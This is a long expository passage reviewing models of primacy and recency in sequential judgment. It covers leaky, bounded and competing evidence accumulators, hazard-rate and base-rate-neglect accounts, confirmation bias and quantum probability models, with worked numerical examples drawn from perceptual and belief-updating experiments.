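In the moving-dots task, a person watches dots on a screen. Some move together to the left or right while the rest jump about at random, and the person says which way the first group is moving. The percentage of dots that move together is the coherence. In the clicks task, the person hears random clicks in both ears and says which side had the higher rate. Each moment provides a little noisy evidence, and someone who wants to be right as often as possible should weight every moment equally.

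### Leak and amplification

A common model of these tasks assumes that the brain keeps a running total, x, of the evidence for "right" minus the evidence for "left":

dx = (λx + input)dt + noise

The input is the evidence arriving at that moment, and λ determines what happens to evidence already in the total. When the display ends at time T, the person answers "right" if x is above zero and "left" if it is below.

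Suppose a sample at time t adds an amount a to the total. From then on, this amount changes at a rate of λ times its own size, so by time T it is a·exp(λ(T − t)). Because the equation is linear, other samples don't alter this contribution, and the final total is the sum of all the contributions plus noise. The weight of a sample is therefore proportional to exp(λ(T − t)).

If λ is negative, the total leaks. The earliest samples have the most time to fade, which gives recency. If λ is positive, early differences grow, which gives primacy. If λ is zero, all samples have the same weight. The table shows weights for ten samples, relative to the last one:

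| λ per sample | 1st sample | 4th sample | 7th sample | 10th sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.2 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| +0.2 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 1 |

With λ = −0.2, the first sample has about 17% of the last one's weight. A judge who averages, giving each new item a constant weight of about 0.18, would produce the same curve.

### Estimating the weights from choices

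Researchers can't observe x directly, so they estimate the weights from people's answers. Because the dots move partly at random, the motion is slightly more rightward at some moments than at others, even when the coherence stays the same. After many trials, a researcher can fit a logistic regression:

log-odds of answering "right" = b₀ + b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ + … + bₙeₙ

Each e is the evidence for "right" at one moment, and each b is the weight of that moment. Plotting the b's by position gives the temporal weighting curve. The approach resembles Schlottmann's factorial design, but it uses random variation in the evidence instead of a planned set of series.

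A simpler method is to take trials with no net motion, sort them by the person's answer, and compare the average evidence at each moment. If the "right" and "left" trials differ a lot early and hardly at all later, the person shows primacy. Researchers can also add a brief pulse of motion at a random time and measure how much it shifts the answers.

Separate weights for every moment are hard to estimate precisely from yes-or-no answers. Lange, Chattoraj and colleagues (2021), in *A confirmation bias in perceptual decision-making due to hierarchical approximate inference*, found that weights restricted to a straight line or an exponential curve predicted new choices better than a more flexible smooth curve. The equation implies an exponential when λ is constant. But an exponential can only rise or only fall, so it would miss the changes of direction within a trial that *Non-monotonic Temporal-Weighting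 Indicates a Dynamically Modulated Evidence-Integration Mechanism* reports.

### Primacy from stopping early

A person can also show primacy without losing or amplifying any evidence if they decide as soon as the total reaches a certain level, called a bound, and ignore later samples. Early samples then count in every trial, while late samples count only when the person is still undecided.

For example, suppose someone watching ten samples reaches the bound after the third sample in 30% of trials, after the sixth in another 30%, and never in the remaining 40%. Averaged over all trials, the first three samples have a weight of roughly 1, the next three 0.7 and the last four 0.4. The weighting curve falls, even though within each trial the person weights every sample they use equally.

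Kiani, Hanks and Shadlen (2008), in *Bounded Integration in Parietal Cortex Underlies Decisions*, studied evidence accumulation in two rhesus monkeys trained on the moving-dots task. The display lasted between 0.08 and 1.5 seconds, and the monkeys answered with an eye movement. Their performance improved with viewing time as perfect accumulation predicts, but only up to about 0.42 seconds. A bound explains this leveling off as well as the leak that many researchers had inferred from similar results, since extra viewing time doesn't help a monkey that has already decided.

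A leak should give later evidence more weight (recency), whereas a bound should favor earlier evidence (primacy). In 18,017 trials with one monkey, Kiani and colleagues raised or lowered the coherence by 3.2 percentage points for 0.2 seconds. Early pulses affected the monkey's choices more than late ones. In the regression for the longer trials, a pulse in the earliest quarter of start times had the same effect as about 1.1 points of extra coherence throughout the trial, and a pulse in the last quarter had almost no effect. The size of the decline is uncertain (0.40 ± 0.19 points per quarter), but its direction supports a bound.

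Kiani and colleagues also fitted a bounded model and a leaky model to accuracy at different viewing times, and the bounded model fit better, with a Bayes factor of about 8 trillion. But they did not test a model in which the running total amplifies early evidence. Such a model also produces primacy, so the result does not show that the monkeys stopped accumulating evidence early.

### Competition between the alternatives

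Amplification can arise from competition between the two possible answers. Usher and McClelland proposed this in *The time course of perceptual choice* (2001), which introduced the leaky, competing accumulator model. The model has a separate total for each answer. Each total leaks at a rate k and suppresses the other at a rate β. Leaving out noise,

dx₁ = (input₁ − kx₁ − βx₂)dt

dx₂ = (input₂ − kx₂ − βx₁)dt

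Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the equation for a single total, with λ = β − k. If suppression is stronger than the leak, the answer that gets ahead early suppresses the other, which produces primacy. If the leak is stronger, the result is recency.

Usher and McClelland tested the model by showing six people a stream of S's and H's and asking which letter was more common. In some trials, the letters were equally common overall, but one appeared more often early and the other more often late. Two people favored the early letter, two favored the late letter, and two showed little bias. Averaging their results could have hidden these opposite biases. People with a stronger bias in either direction tended to be less accurate when one letter was more common overall, as expected if it is best to weight early and late evidence equally.

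Tsetsos, Gao and colleagues (2012), in *Using time-varying evidence to test models of decision dynamics*, repeated the moving-dots experiment with people. Three participants had to answer within 0.3 seconds of a signal at the end of the display. All three showed primacy, and one almost completely ignored the second half of the evidence except in the shortest trials.

Seven other participants, who had a full second to answer and saw more long displays, showed much weaker primacy. This resembles Kruglanski and Freund's finding that time pressure increases primacy in impressions. However, the participants and display lengths also differed, so we can't attribute the whole difference to time pressure.

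Two of the ten participants showed primacy in short trials that became weaker, or turned into recency, in longer ones. A fixed bound can't easily explain this, because in a longer trial a person is more likely to have decided before the late evidence arrives. The competing accumulator model can explain it because neither total can fall below zero. Once the smaller total reaches zero, the gap between the two stops growing. If the evidence then changes direction, a longer trial gives the smaller total more time to overtake the larger one.

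Hogarth and Einhorn expect the opposite, that longer series push toward primacy. But these trials lasted at most about two seconds and presented evidence in a continuous stream, so they don't directly contradict that prediction.

Very short trials can also hide a leak. *The computations that support simple decision-making* notes that even when evidence leaks rapidly in a model, early evidence can still influence a quick decision because some of it remains. It adds that most studies in which the evidence switches from favoring one option to favoring the other have found signs of a leak.

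### Counting early evidence twice

Leaks, bounds and competition can each explain primacy or recency, but they don't predict which tasks will show primacy. Lange and colleagues tried to predict this from the evidence itself.

They compare the problem to one that doctors face. A doctor suspects a certain disease and mentions it to a radiologist, who then examines a blurry X-ray. The radiologist's report will partly reflect the doctor's suspicion, so a doctor who treats the report as independent evidence counts the suspicion twice.

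Lange and colleagues propose that something similar happens between the parts of the brain that make a decision and those that process what we see. Someone who has started to believe that the dots are moving right expects to see rightward motion, and this expectation affects how the brain interprets the next moment of an unclear display. An ideal observer would subtract the expectation before updating the belief. If the brain subtracts too little, it counts early evidence repeatedly, which produces a primacy effect.

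The strength of this effect depends on how well the correct answer predicts the evidence at each moment, which Lange and colleagues call category information. They use "sensory information" for how clearly a person can perceive that evidence. In the moving-dots task, the motion is hard to see at each moment but keeps the same overall direction, so sensory information is low and category information is high. In the clicks task, every click is easy to hear, but knowing which side has more clicks barely helps predict where the next one will come from.

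In their model, the double counting operates alongside a leak. The next table uses invented numbers to show how the same leak can give either order effect:

| | Unclear moments that usually agree | Clear moments that often disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the current total counted again at each step | 10% | 2% |
| Share of the current total lost to the leak | 5% | 5% |
| Net change in earlier evidence at each step | +5% | −3% |
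| Weight of the first of ten samples relative to the last | 1.55 (primacy) | 0.76 (recency) |

Previous experiments seemed to fit this pattern. Those that found primacy had mostly used unclear but consistent evidence, while those that found equal weights or recency had used clear but inconsistent evidence. Lange and colleagues consider this weak support, because they had to use judgment to classify the earlier tasks.

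They therefore ran their own experiment with 12 observers. Each trial showed ten patterns for 83 milliseconds each, and observers said whether the patterns leaned mostly left or right. In one condition, visual noise blurred the patterns, but nearly all leaned the same way. In the other, each pattern was clear, but the patterns often disagreed. The researchers matched accuracy between the conditions in the trials they analyzed, so the conditions did not differ simply in difficulty.

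The weights were mostly flat or falling when the patterns were unclear, and mostly flat or rising when the patterns were clear but inconsistent. All 12 observers shifted in the predicted direction between the two conditions, and the shift was statistically significant for nine. Three observers were also authors, but the researchers found no difference between them and the others.

Lange and colleagues also checked whether a bound could explain the primacy. They fitted a model with both a bound and a λ that could be positive or negative. Setting λ to zero eliminated about 99% of the primacy effect, while removing the bound instead eliminated about 18%. The figures add up to more than 100% because the two interact, with amplification making the total reach the bound more often. One observer showed slight primacy even with clear patterns, mainly because of the bound.

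The fit is good evidence that these observers amplified early evidence rather than stopping early. It is weaker evidence for the double-counting mechanism, because competition between two totals can also make λ positive. The shift between conditions is better evidence for that mechanism, because the double-counting account predicted it.

The shift might also occur because observers who see clear patterns keep changing direction suspect that the correct answer is changing too, which would make a stronger leak reasonable. In the 2020 preprint of the paper, Lange, Chattoraj and colleagues consider this possibility and say that their data can't show whether the leak was the same in both conditions.

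### Averaging squares and snacks

*People display consistent recency and primacy effects in behavior and neural activity* (Yoo, Bahg and colleagues, 2025) compared how the same people make perceptual judgments, such as which way dots are moving, and value judgments, such as which snack to choose.

The 38 participants included in the analysis saw 30 pairs of images per trial, each for 1.3 to 1.5 seconds. In the perceptual task, each pair was two grids of black and white squares. In the value-based task, it was two snack foods that the participant had rated beforehand. Participants used a joystick to report continuously which side had contained more white squares or better snacks so far, and by how much. They earned more money the closer their reports stayed to the true average, which weights all pairs equally.

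The researchers estimated a weight for each pair. Apart from a small minimum, the weight of pair i out of n was

1 − (1 − pⁱ)(1 − rⁿ⁻ⁱ⁺¹)

Here p controls how far extra weight extends from the start of the series, and r controls how far it extends back from the end. Both ends can therefore count more than the middle, which isn't possible with a constant λ. With p = 0.3, r = 0.8 and 30 pairs, for example, the first pair has a weight of 0.30, the fifteenth 0.03 and the last 0.80.

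In each task, 34 of the 38 participants had a higher r than p, so late pairs generally counted more than early ones. Participants' balance between p and r also correlated across tasks at 0.66, meaning that those who relied heavily on recent grids tended to rely heavily on recent snacks.

Participants responded less to each new pair as a trial went on. Computing a plain average requires this, but the recency effect implies that their responsiveness fell too slowly. Hogarth and Einhorn also expect sensitivity to decline during a long series, but here the decline was too small to produce primacy in most people.

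Some of the recency may come from participants who misunderstood the task. Yoo and colleagues excluded one person who said afterwards that they had reported each pair separately instead of the average. Of the remaining participants, 13 in the perceptual task and five in the value-based task gave reports closer overall to the latest pair than to the true average. If some of them also misunderstood the instructions, their reports would inflate both the recency effect and the consistency between tasks. Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the whole result, since recency was much more common than such extreme reports.

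The continuous reports are another limitation because they resemble step-by-step responding, which often produces recency with verbal evidence too. The study by Yoo and colleagues therefore doesn't establish whether the same people would have shown recency if they had answered only at the end.

### From seconds to minutes

The equation in these models carries over easily to someone who reads a case file over several minutes, but λ may mean something different. In a steady stream of dots, a leak per second and a leak per item are equivalent. When a reader pauses between pages, only a leak per second continues during the pause.

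If evidence leaked as fast during reading as it does in some perceptual models, a reader would retain almost none of it. In the leaky model fitted by Kiani and colleagues, evidence lost about 63% of its influence every 0.3 seconds. At that rate, the second-to-last pair in Yoo and colleagues' task would have had less than 1% of the weight of the last one. Everyone's reports should then have followed the latest pair almost exactly, but on average they were closer to the running average.

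Even in perception, evidence doesn't necessarily fade during a pause. In *Perceptual glimpses are locally accumulated and globally maintained at distinct processing levels*, participants saw two pulses of coherent motion separated by a gap of random motion. Longer gaps did not generally reduce accuracy, so there was no sign of a leak. Participants were more accurate when the stronger pulse came first, a primacy effect consistent with a bound. Similarly, in Rottman and Zhang's medicine study, spreading events over 24 days instead of a few minutes did not produce the extreme recency expected if evidence leaked with each passing second.

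For verbal evidence, it makes more sense to measure the leak per item. Benjamin's estimate that people carry over about 0.88 of their existing log-odds after each signal corresponds to a λ of about −0.13 per signal. After ten signals, the first would have about 32% of the last one's weight. This describes the size of the recency effect but doesn't explain it, since forgetting or averaging could produce the same effect without the kind of leak that perceptual models assume. A single value of λ is also unlikely to fit everyone. Tsetsos, Pfeffer and colleagues (2015) note in *Action Planning and the Timescale of Evidence Accumulation* that how long people retain evidence varies widely between individuals and situations.

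A bound is easier to imagine in a slower task, where a juror who has reached a firm opinion may stop paying attention, much as in Kruglanski's account of freezing. But a bound can't explain the recency in many experiments with mock jurors and investors, including some that asked only for a final judgment. *The Effects of Evidence Bounds on Decision-Making* lists bounds outside perception as an important subject for future research. With written evidence, researchers could look for a bound by checking whether people skim or skip later pages after forming an opinion.

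Double counting may be the most promising of these ideas for longer tasks. In their preprint, Lange and colleagues argue that the same problem arises whenever people interpret each new item while tracking a longer-term pattern. They cite a slower task, with clear but inconsistent evidence, in which people weighted early and late trials nearly equally. That fits their account, but an unbiased judge would also weight the trials equally. Another study they cite used evidence more likely to cause primacy, but did not examine order effects.

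For verbal evidence, their account predicts primacy when items are vague and people expect them to agree, and equal weighting or recency when items are clear and conflict. Asch's trait lists loosely fit the first prediction, because words such as "impulsive" and "critical" are open to interpretation and people probably expect a person's traits to fit together. Mock trials with clearly incriminating and exonerating evidence fit the second, since they often produce recency. But the two kinds of study differ in many other ways, so a proper test would vary how clear witness statements are and how often they agree, while keeping overall difficulty the same.

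Readers also have more control over the evidence than observers do. According to *Dynamics of decision-making*, people making fast perceptual decisions control only how they weight incoming evidence and when they stop. A reader can go back to an earlier page, and a later page can explain or discredit an earlier one. None of the equations here allow for such revisions, because they keep only a running total.

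One person's weighting curve is also much harder to measure with verbal evidence. One of Tsetsos and colleagues' participants completed 46 sessions of 900 trials in a single experiment, whereas a mock juror usually judges one case. Researchers could ask each person to judge many short cases, but practice might change how people weigh the evidence. Combining single verdicts from many people avoids this problem, but opposite biases could then cancel out, as they could have among Usher and McClelland's six participants.

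## Adaptive and Bayesian explanations

Leaky integration loses useful information only if the old evidence is still relevant, and many things people judge can change. Last week's reviews of a restaurant are a better guide to tonight's dinner than reviews from before the chef left, so a diner who gives the recent reviews more weight is not making a mistake.

### When the state can change

Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, worked out how much to discount old evidence when the state can switch between two possibilities. The hazard rate, H, is the probability of a switch between one item and the next. If the current belief has log-odds L, the judge first allows for a possible switch:

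ψ = L + ln[(1 − H)/H + exp(−L)] − ln[(1 − H)/H + exp(L)]

The judge then adds the log-odds of the new item to ψ, as usual under Bayes' rule. The first step is simpler in probabilities, where a belief of p becomes (1 − H)p + H(1 − p).

Suppose a technician tests a machine once a day. The machine is in either good or poor condition, with a 10% chance of switching overnight. A pass is four times as likely if the condition is good, and a fail is four times as likely if it is poor. Starting at even odds, the technician's belief that the machine is in good condition should go as follows:

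| Order of results | After the first test | The next morning | After the second test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass, then fail | 80% | 74% | 42% |
| Fail, then pass | 20% | 26% | 58% |

In the first row, the log-odds fall overnight from 1.39 to 1.05, and the failed test then lowers them by 1.39 to −0.34. If the machine couldn't change, the technician would end at 50% in either order.

This recency is correct only if the manager asks about the machine's current condition. The first test should count more if the manager asks about the first day, and the tests should count equally if the question is about the average over both days. Rottman and Zhang asked about the medicine's average effect, so the possibility of change doesn't justify recency in the answers to their question.

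When H is 0, ψ equals L and the judge accumulates evidence perfectly. When H is 0.5, ψ is always 0 and only the latest item matters. Between these values, a weak belief keeps a fraction of about 1 − 2H of its log-odds, much as it would with a constant leak, while the log-odds of a strong belief cannot exceed ln[(1 − H)/H]. With H at 0.1, the technician can never start a day more than 90% sure, however many tests the machine has passed.

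The ceiling makes Hogarth and Einhorn's contrast effect seem less strange. In a stable world, a failed test that should lower a belief of 50% to 20% should lower a belief of 99% only to 96%. With H at 0.1, the same test should lower the 99% belief to 67%, a slightly bigger drop than the one from 50%.

### Whether people adjust to the rate of change

Glaze and colleagues tested 48 people on a task with two triangles on a screen. On each trial a star appeared, and participants judged from its position which triangle had produced it. The correct triangle switched at a rate that varied between blocks from 0.05 to 0.95, and nobody told the participants the rate.

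The researchers estimated the H that best explained each person's choices in each block. This estimate rose with the true switch rate in 47 of the 48 participants, but typically only about 0.4 times as much. People behaved as if they overestimated low switch rates and underestimated high ones.

Adapting to one rate reduces accuracy at the other. When the star's position was only weak evidence, participants in blocks with a low H were right 81% of the time if there had been no switch, but only 50% just after one. In blocks with a high H, the figures were 57% and 74%. For 34 of the 48 participants, the full equation fitted their choices better than a leak that ignored the strength of the belief.

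In a second task, 13 people watched moving dots that reversed direction either 0.1 or 2 times per second on average. Their choices implied rates of about 0.37 and 1.13, so they again overestimated the low rate.

This could explain some of the recency in experiments where nothing changes. In urn experiments, people carry over about 0.88 of their existing log-odds at each draw. For weak beliefs, that share would be correct if there were a 6% chance that the urn was switched before each draw. But researchers tell participants that the urn stays the same, so participants would have to disbelieve this or discount earlier evidence out of habit.

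One result in *Interacting with volatile environments stabilizes hidden-state inference and its brain signatures* (2021) suggests that an estimated H is more than a relabeling of how much someone discounts earlier evidence. Participants' choices implied a rate of 0.191 when they only observed the evidence and 0.115 when their own actions produced it. Without telling them, the researchers set the true rate to 0.083 in stable blocks and 0.167 in volatile ones. As the estimates predicted, participants were more accurate as actors in the stable blocks and as observers in the volatile ones.

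People can also learn how much the latest event should count. Jones and Sieck (2003), in *Learning Myopia*, had people diagnose fictitious patients with one of two diseases and told them the answer after each case. The chance that a patient had the same disease as the previous one was 70% in one group, 30% in another, and 50% in a control group. The previous patient's disease influenced diagnoses more in the 70% group than in the control group, and less in the 30% group. Standard models of category learning, in which recency comes from a fixed learning rate or from fading memory, predict no such difference. The finding concerns influence from one patient to the next, but it is hard to explain if recency comes only from limited memory.

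### When early evidence affects the meaning of later evidence

A more precise estimate should move less with each new item, but, as with the marbles in an urn, this alone doesn't justify primacy.

Early evidence can also determine how to interpret later evidence. Suppose a witness identifies a suspect. If the witness was wearing glasses, the identification is four times as likely when the suspect is guilty as when the suspect is innocent. Without glasses, the identification is worthless. A juror who starts at 50% on both the suspect's guilt and whether the witness wore glasses should move to 65% on guilt after the identification. If a police officer then testifies that the witness's glasses were at home, the juror should return to 50%. If the officer testifies first, the identification should not move the juror at all.

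Bayes' rule therefore gives 50% in both orders, but a juror who remembers only the 65%, and not where it came from, cannot tell how much of it to undo. In a task like this, an order effect could come from remembering too little about the earlier evidence, even if every update was reasonable at the time.

People often seem reluctant to rely on a stored belief. In *Do Individuals Treat Their Posterior Beliefs as Sufficient Statistics?*, Kang, Agranov and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of updating tasks and asked what they would like to use when new information arrived. Most (68%) preferred to go back to the earlier signals rather than rely on the belief they had formed. The preference was stronger among people who were less confident in that belief.

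Sometimes the order of events is part of the evidence. A nurse who checks a patient's allergies before giving a drug has acted properly, but one who checks only afterward has not. Judging these cases differently is not an order effect in the sense used here, because the evidence differs.

### Base-rate neglect in a series

If people believe that the state is fixed and still show recency, they may be giving too little weight to what they already believed. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect, after problems in which people who hear of a positive medical test forget how rare the disease is. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019), in *Base-Rate Neglect*, extend the idea to a series by assuming that each new belief becomes the base rate for the next update. With a separate weight for the evidence, the rule is

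new log-odds = ω₁ × old log-odds + ω₂ × evidence

A value of ω₁ below 1 gives recency, and a value above 1 gives primacy. The averages from urn experiments (ω₁ = 0.88 and ω₂ = 0.53) are an example of recency.

A person with ω₁ below 1 never becomes certain. With those averages, an endless run of signals that each favor a hypothesis by 3 to 2 would raise the belief to about 86% at most.

Weak support can even lower a strong belief. Benjamin and colleagues cite an experiment by Griffin and Tversky in which people learned that a coin had a 90% chance of being biased toward heads. Seeing 6 heads in 10 spins should have raised that probability to 95%, but the median answer was 70%. Averaging in estimation mode produces the same pattern, so results like this do not distinguish between the two explanations.

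Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues (2022) tested the rule with longer series in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*. A computer chose one of two boxes with opposite mixtures of blue and green beads (51:49, 60:40 or 90:10) and drew eight beads from it. Participants estimated the probability of each box before the first bead and after every bead, and accurate estimates improved their chances of keeping their full bonus. The beads stayed on the screen. Many sequences came in pairs, one the reverse of the other.

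The researchers found recency in both studies, which analyzed 151 and 116 people. Final estimates for the correct box were higher when most of the beads favoring it came late. In the first study, ω₁ varied a lot between people but tended to be below 1, and about 93% of values were above roughly 0.75.

To illustrate the rule, Ashinoff and colleagues simulate a judge with ω₁ = 0.88 and, for the 60:40 boxes, ω₂ = 0.51. If five beads favor the correct box and three favor the other, this judge gives the correct box a final probability of 63% when the five come last and 50% when they come first. The correct probability is 69% in either order.

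These results probably understate how much people differ. The researchers excluded anyone whose answers fitted a simpler strategy better than belief updating, including five people in the first study who seemed to follow only the latest bead.

Ashinoff and colleagues then asked why people neglect their earlier beliefs. People may suspect that the box might change. They may also remember their own belief imprecisely, in which case it makes sense to rely on it less. If the log-odds a person must remember typically have a variance of 0.2, and memory adds noise with a variance of 0.03, the best weight for the remembered belief is roughly 0.2/0.23, or 0.87.

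If memory noise is the reason, people with a low ω₁ should also answer less consistently when they see the same beads again. They did, and ω₁ had a correlation of −0.46 with the variability of a person's answers. The model of suspected change that the researchers examined does not predict this correlation, although they say other versions might still account for it. Careless answering could also produce it, but simulations suggested random errors of a realistic size would not distort the estimates of ω₁ much.

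### People who overreact to the last signal

The same rule does not describe Sarnoff's participants well. Order affected the answers of a quarter to a third of them, and these people mainly overreacted to a conflicting final signal. The tendency was stable, since people who showed it after three signals usually showed it again after four (a correlation of about 0.7).

Base-rate neglect, with the average weights from urn experiments, predicts that order matters a little at every position. If three signals favor a state, one opposes it, and each is 60% reliable, the predicted final belief is about 59% if the conflicting signal comes second, 58% if third and 57% if last. In Sarnoff's data, moving the conflicting signal from second to third changed the average by about 1 point, and moving it from third to last changed it by about 10.

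Among the order-dependent participants, the average belief was 38 points lower when the conflicting signal came last than when it came earlier. When it came earlier, they were within a few points of the correct 69%, so their average after a conflicting last signal must have been near 30%. Someone who used only the last signal should have said 40%. Neglecting earlier evidence therefore cannot fully explain their answers, and they must also have exaggerated the last signal.

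Participants exaggerated the conflicting signal less outside a series. When Sarnoff gave them a similar starting probability and a single conflicting signal, their answers were 19 points higher than at the end of the series. They seem to have reacted to the break in a run. This counts against base-rate neglect and the hazard-rate equation with a fixed H, because in both the new belief depends only on the old belief and the new item.

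Sarnoff's and Ashinoff's experiments used similar tasks and kept the evidence visible throughout, but recency looks like a small, widespread tendency in one and a large error by a minority in the other. Part of the difference may come from the analysis, because in a model with one ω₁ per person, everyone discounts to some degree. Fitting both kinds of model to both datasets would help settle this.

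### Giving the latest study more weight

Some people may give the last item extra weight because they think it deserves it. Schreiner, Quevedo Pütter and Rebholz (2024), in *Time for an Update*, showed 297 people 20 psychological hypotheses, for example that hungry people are more cooperative. Each hypothesis came with the results of 4 to 12 invented studies, displayed together along a timeline. Participants rated the likelihood of each hypothesis before and after seeing the results.

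People gave higher final ratings when the most recent study had found the effect than when it had not, a pattern the researchers call a "weight-last-stronger" strategy. The main analysis found no sign that people also updated less when the results were more evenly split.

Participants could look at the whole timeline for as long as they liked before answering on the next page, so forgetting the early studies is an unlikely explanation. Schreiner and colleagues suggest that giving the last study extra weight may be sensible because later studies can build on earlier ones. That would be a good reason in real science, but the instructions here described all the studies as similarly high in quality. The design varied only the last result, so it can't show whether people also gave the second-to-last study extra weight.

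### Training

If recency comes from not knowing how much to trust the evidence, it should fade with experience. Wang, Zhang and Johnson (2000), in *Human Belief Revision and the Order Effect*, tested this with 140 students who played a naval officer identifying aircraft. The students learned whether a plane was on a commercial route and whether it answered a warning, and after each fact they rated how likely the plane was to be friendly.

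Before training, the average final rating was 41.9 when the favorable fact came first and 50.8 when it came last. The students then completed four blocks of 36 trials in which they could find out the plane's true identity. The recency effect was still there after the first block but had disappeared by the third.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to confidence, which grows with experience and makes people change their minds less when they learn a new fact. The students' ratings did swing less as training went on, significantly in two of the three groups.

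The belief-adjustment model can account for this too. The recency effect it predicts is proportional to the product of the two adjustments, so if both shrink by half, an effect of 9 points falls to about 2, which would be hard to detect. A simpler explanation is that the students stopped updating. There were only four combinations of facts, and after seeing the same combination dozens of times, a student could just remember how often such planes turned out to be friendly.

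Order effects persisted despite training in the 2010 aircraft study and the 1993 study of consistent evidence, so training may help only when people can learn the answer to each combination of evidence. Someone judging a long, unique record cannot rely on a learned answer.

### Confirmation bias as a source of primacy

People give too little weight to their existing beliefs in base-rate neglect and too much in confirmation bias. Benjamin and colleagues describe a model by Rabin and Schrag in which people sometimes misread evidence against their current view as evidence for it.

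Suppose a juror mistakes conflicting evidence for supporting evidence 30% of the time and otherwise follows Bayes' rule. The juror hears one item that favors guilt by 4 to 1 and then one that favors innocence by 4 to 1. The juror's belief in guilt ends at 50% if both items are read correctly and at 94% if the second is misread. The average is 63%, compared with 37% in the opposite order, a primacy effect of 26 points.

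Testimony is much easier to misread than the color of a bead, which may partly explain why urn experiments often produce recency, while jurors who lean toward one side distort what they hear next. Lange and colleagues' account of double counting in perception also predicts primacy when evidence is unclear.

Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026) argue in *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* that one form of the bias is optimal. They use quantum probability to model someone who must decide between two hypotheses and can choose where to get evidence, such as which newspaper to read.

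Each source answers yes or no to hypothesis B. In the paper's example, the best source for someone who favors neither hypothesis is right 69% of the time, whichever hypothesis is true. As the person becomes more confident in B, the best source approaches one that always answers yes if B is true and answers yes 85% of the time if B is false. This source is biased toward B, but a no from it would prove B wrong. According to Brody and colleagues, repeatedly choosing sources this way takes very little memory, and the chance of error falls exponentially with the number of items.

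The argument justifies choosing a friendly source, but not misreading a hostile one. The person in the model knows the source's bias and corrects for it, so support from a friendly newspaper changes their belief only slightly. A newspaper that always supported B would be useless to them.

The result also bears only indirectly on order effects. It matters only outside the order-reversal design, where an early impression can determine which evidence a person looks for next. Two people who start with different items may then end up with different evidence, and their disagreement would look like primacy even if both had weighed their evidence correctly.

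### Whether a rational explanation can fail

A researcher can find a rational explanation for almost any result. Equal weights can be explained by a belief that the state is fixed, recency by an expectation of change or distrust of memory, and primacy by an efficient search for evidence. Brody and colleagues review other possible explanations from earlier work, including that repeating a previous choice is simpler and that a moderate confirmation bias can help groups. A weighting curve is not evidence for an explanation that the researcher chose after seeing it.

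The charge is weaker when the researcher controls the condition that is supposed to matter. Glaze and colleagues set the hazard rate themselves, and participants could have failed to respond to it. Jones and Sieck likewise decided in advance how often diseases would repeat. But participants in the triangles task adjusted less than half as much as they should have. Glaze and colleagues suggest that people may come to the task expecting neither perfect stability nor constant change. That is plausible, but testing it would require measuring those expectations separately, for instance by asking people how often they think the state switches.

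A rational response can still produce an incorrect judgment. Someone with a noisy memory may do well to give less weight to what they remember, but would judge more accurately with good notes.

Hazard-rate updating and base-rate neglect are hard to tell apart when beliefs are weak. The table shows how much of a belief remains just before the next item arrives, using ω₁ = 0.88 and the matching hazard rate of 0.06:

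| Current belief | Base-rate neglect | Hazard-rate updating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 59% | 59% |
| 80% | 77% | 76% |
| 98% | 97% | 92% |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 94% |

A series with strong evidence would therefore separate them better than one with weak evidence. Changing the task should separate them more clearly still, and would also distinguish both from confirmation bias. The next table gives the predictions that follow from each explanation, treating base-rate neglect as a response to noisy memory:

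| Change to the task | Suspected change in the state | Base-rate neglect | Confirmation bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Make switches more frequent and let people learn this | More recency | No difference | No difference |
| Ask about the state at the start of the series | Primacy | Still recency | Still primacy |
| Keep the person's last estimate on the screen | No difference | Less recency | No difference |
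| Make items harder to misread but no stronger | No difference | No difference | Less primacy |

Of these, researchers have tested the effect of H most directly. In the bead task, participants could see all the earlier beads but had to remember what they had concluded from them. Keeping the last estimate on the screen would be an easy addition.

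## Quantum probability models and their classical rivals

The explanations so far keep ordinary probability theory as the standard and offer reasons why people depart from it. Quantum models of judgment instead use the probability theory that physicists use to predict quantum measurements, in which measuring A before B can give different results from measuring B before A. Busemeyer and colleagues use only the mathematics and say explicitly that they are not claiming the brain is a quantum computer. They leave open how neurons might implement the mathematics.

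The models rest on the fairly ordinary psychological idea that people often form an opinion only when asked for one, and that answering changes their state of mind for the next question.

### Beliefs as arrows

The simplest quantum model represents a belief as a vector of length 1 and each answer to a question as a direction, with "yes" and "no" at right angles. The probability of an answer is the squared cosine of the angle between the belief and that answer's direction. After the person answers, the model projects the belief onto the chosen answer's direction and rescales it to length 1, so the belief points in that direction.

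*A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) illustrates question order effects with a 1997 Gallup poll of 1,002 people. Half were asked whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, then whether Al Gore was. The other half were asked about Gore first. Clinton received 50% agreement when he came first and 57% when he came second. Gore received 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second.

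Their worked example exaggerates this pattern. "Yes to Clinton" is at 0°, "yes to Gore" at 45° and the respondent's belief at 33.2°. If the Clinton question comes first, the probability of a yes is cos²(33.2°), or 70%. If the Gore question comes first, the probability is 96%, because the belief is only 11.8° from "yes to Gore". After either answer to the first question, the belief is 45° from both answers to the second, so the second question gets a yes half the time.

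| Order | Yes to both | Yes to the first question only | Yes to the second question only | No to both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinton, then Gore | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Gore, then Clinton | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The chance of answering yes to both questions depends on their order because the two projections do not commute, so swapping them changes the result. If they do commute, the questions are "compatible", and the model makes the same predictions as ordinary probability theory.

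Busemeyer and colleagues expect people to treat questions as compatible when they have a lot of experience with the combinations involved. This fits the finding that the students stopped showing a recency effect after dozens of practice trials with the same few facts about aircraft. Urn experiments fit the theory less well, because people show recency there too, even though Busemeyer and colleagues agree that draws from an urn call for ordinary probability. The researchers suggest that people may accept some inaccuracy in exchange for a simpler way to represent their uncertainty.

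Gallup's respondents received no evidence between the two questions, so the poll shows an effect of question order rather than evidence order. To explain judgments based on evidence, the model must specify how evidence changes the belief.

### The quantum inference model

Trueblood and Busemeyer's version for jurors divides a belief into four parts by pairing guilt or innocence with evidence that points toward or away from guilt. The juror can look at the case from a neutral viewpoint, the prosecution's or the defense's. Changing viewpoint rotates the set of directions in which the juror describes the belief.

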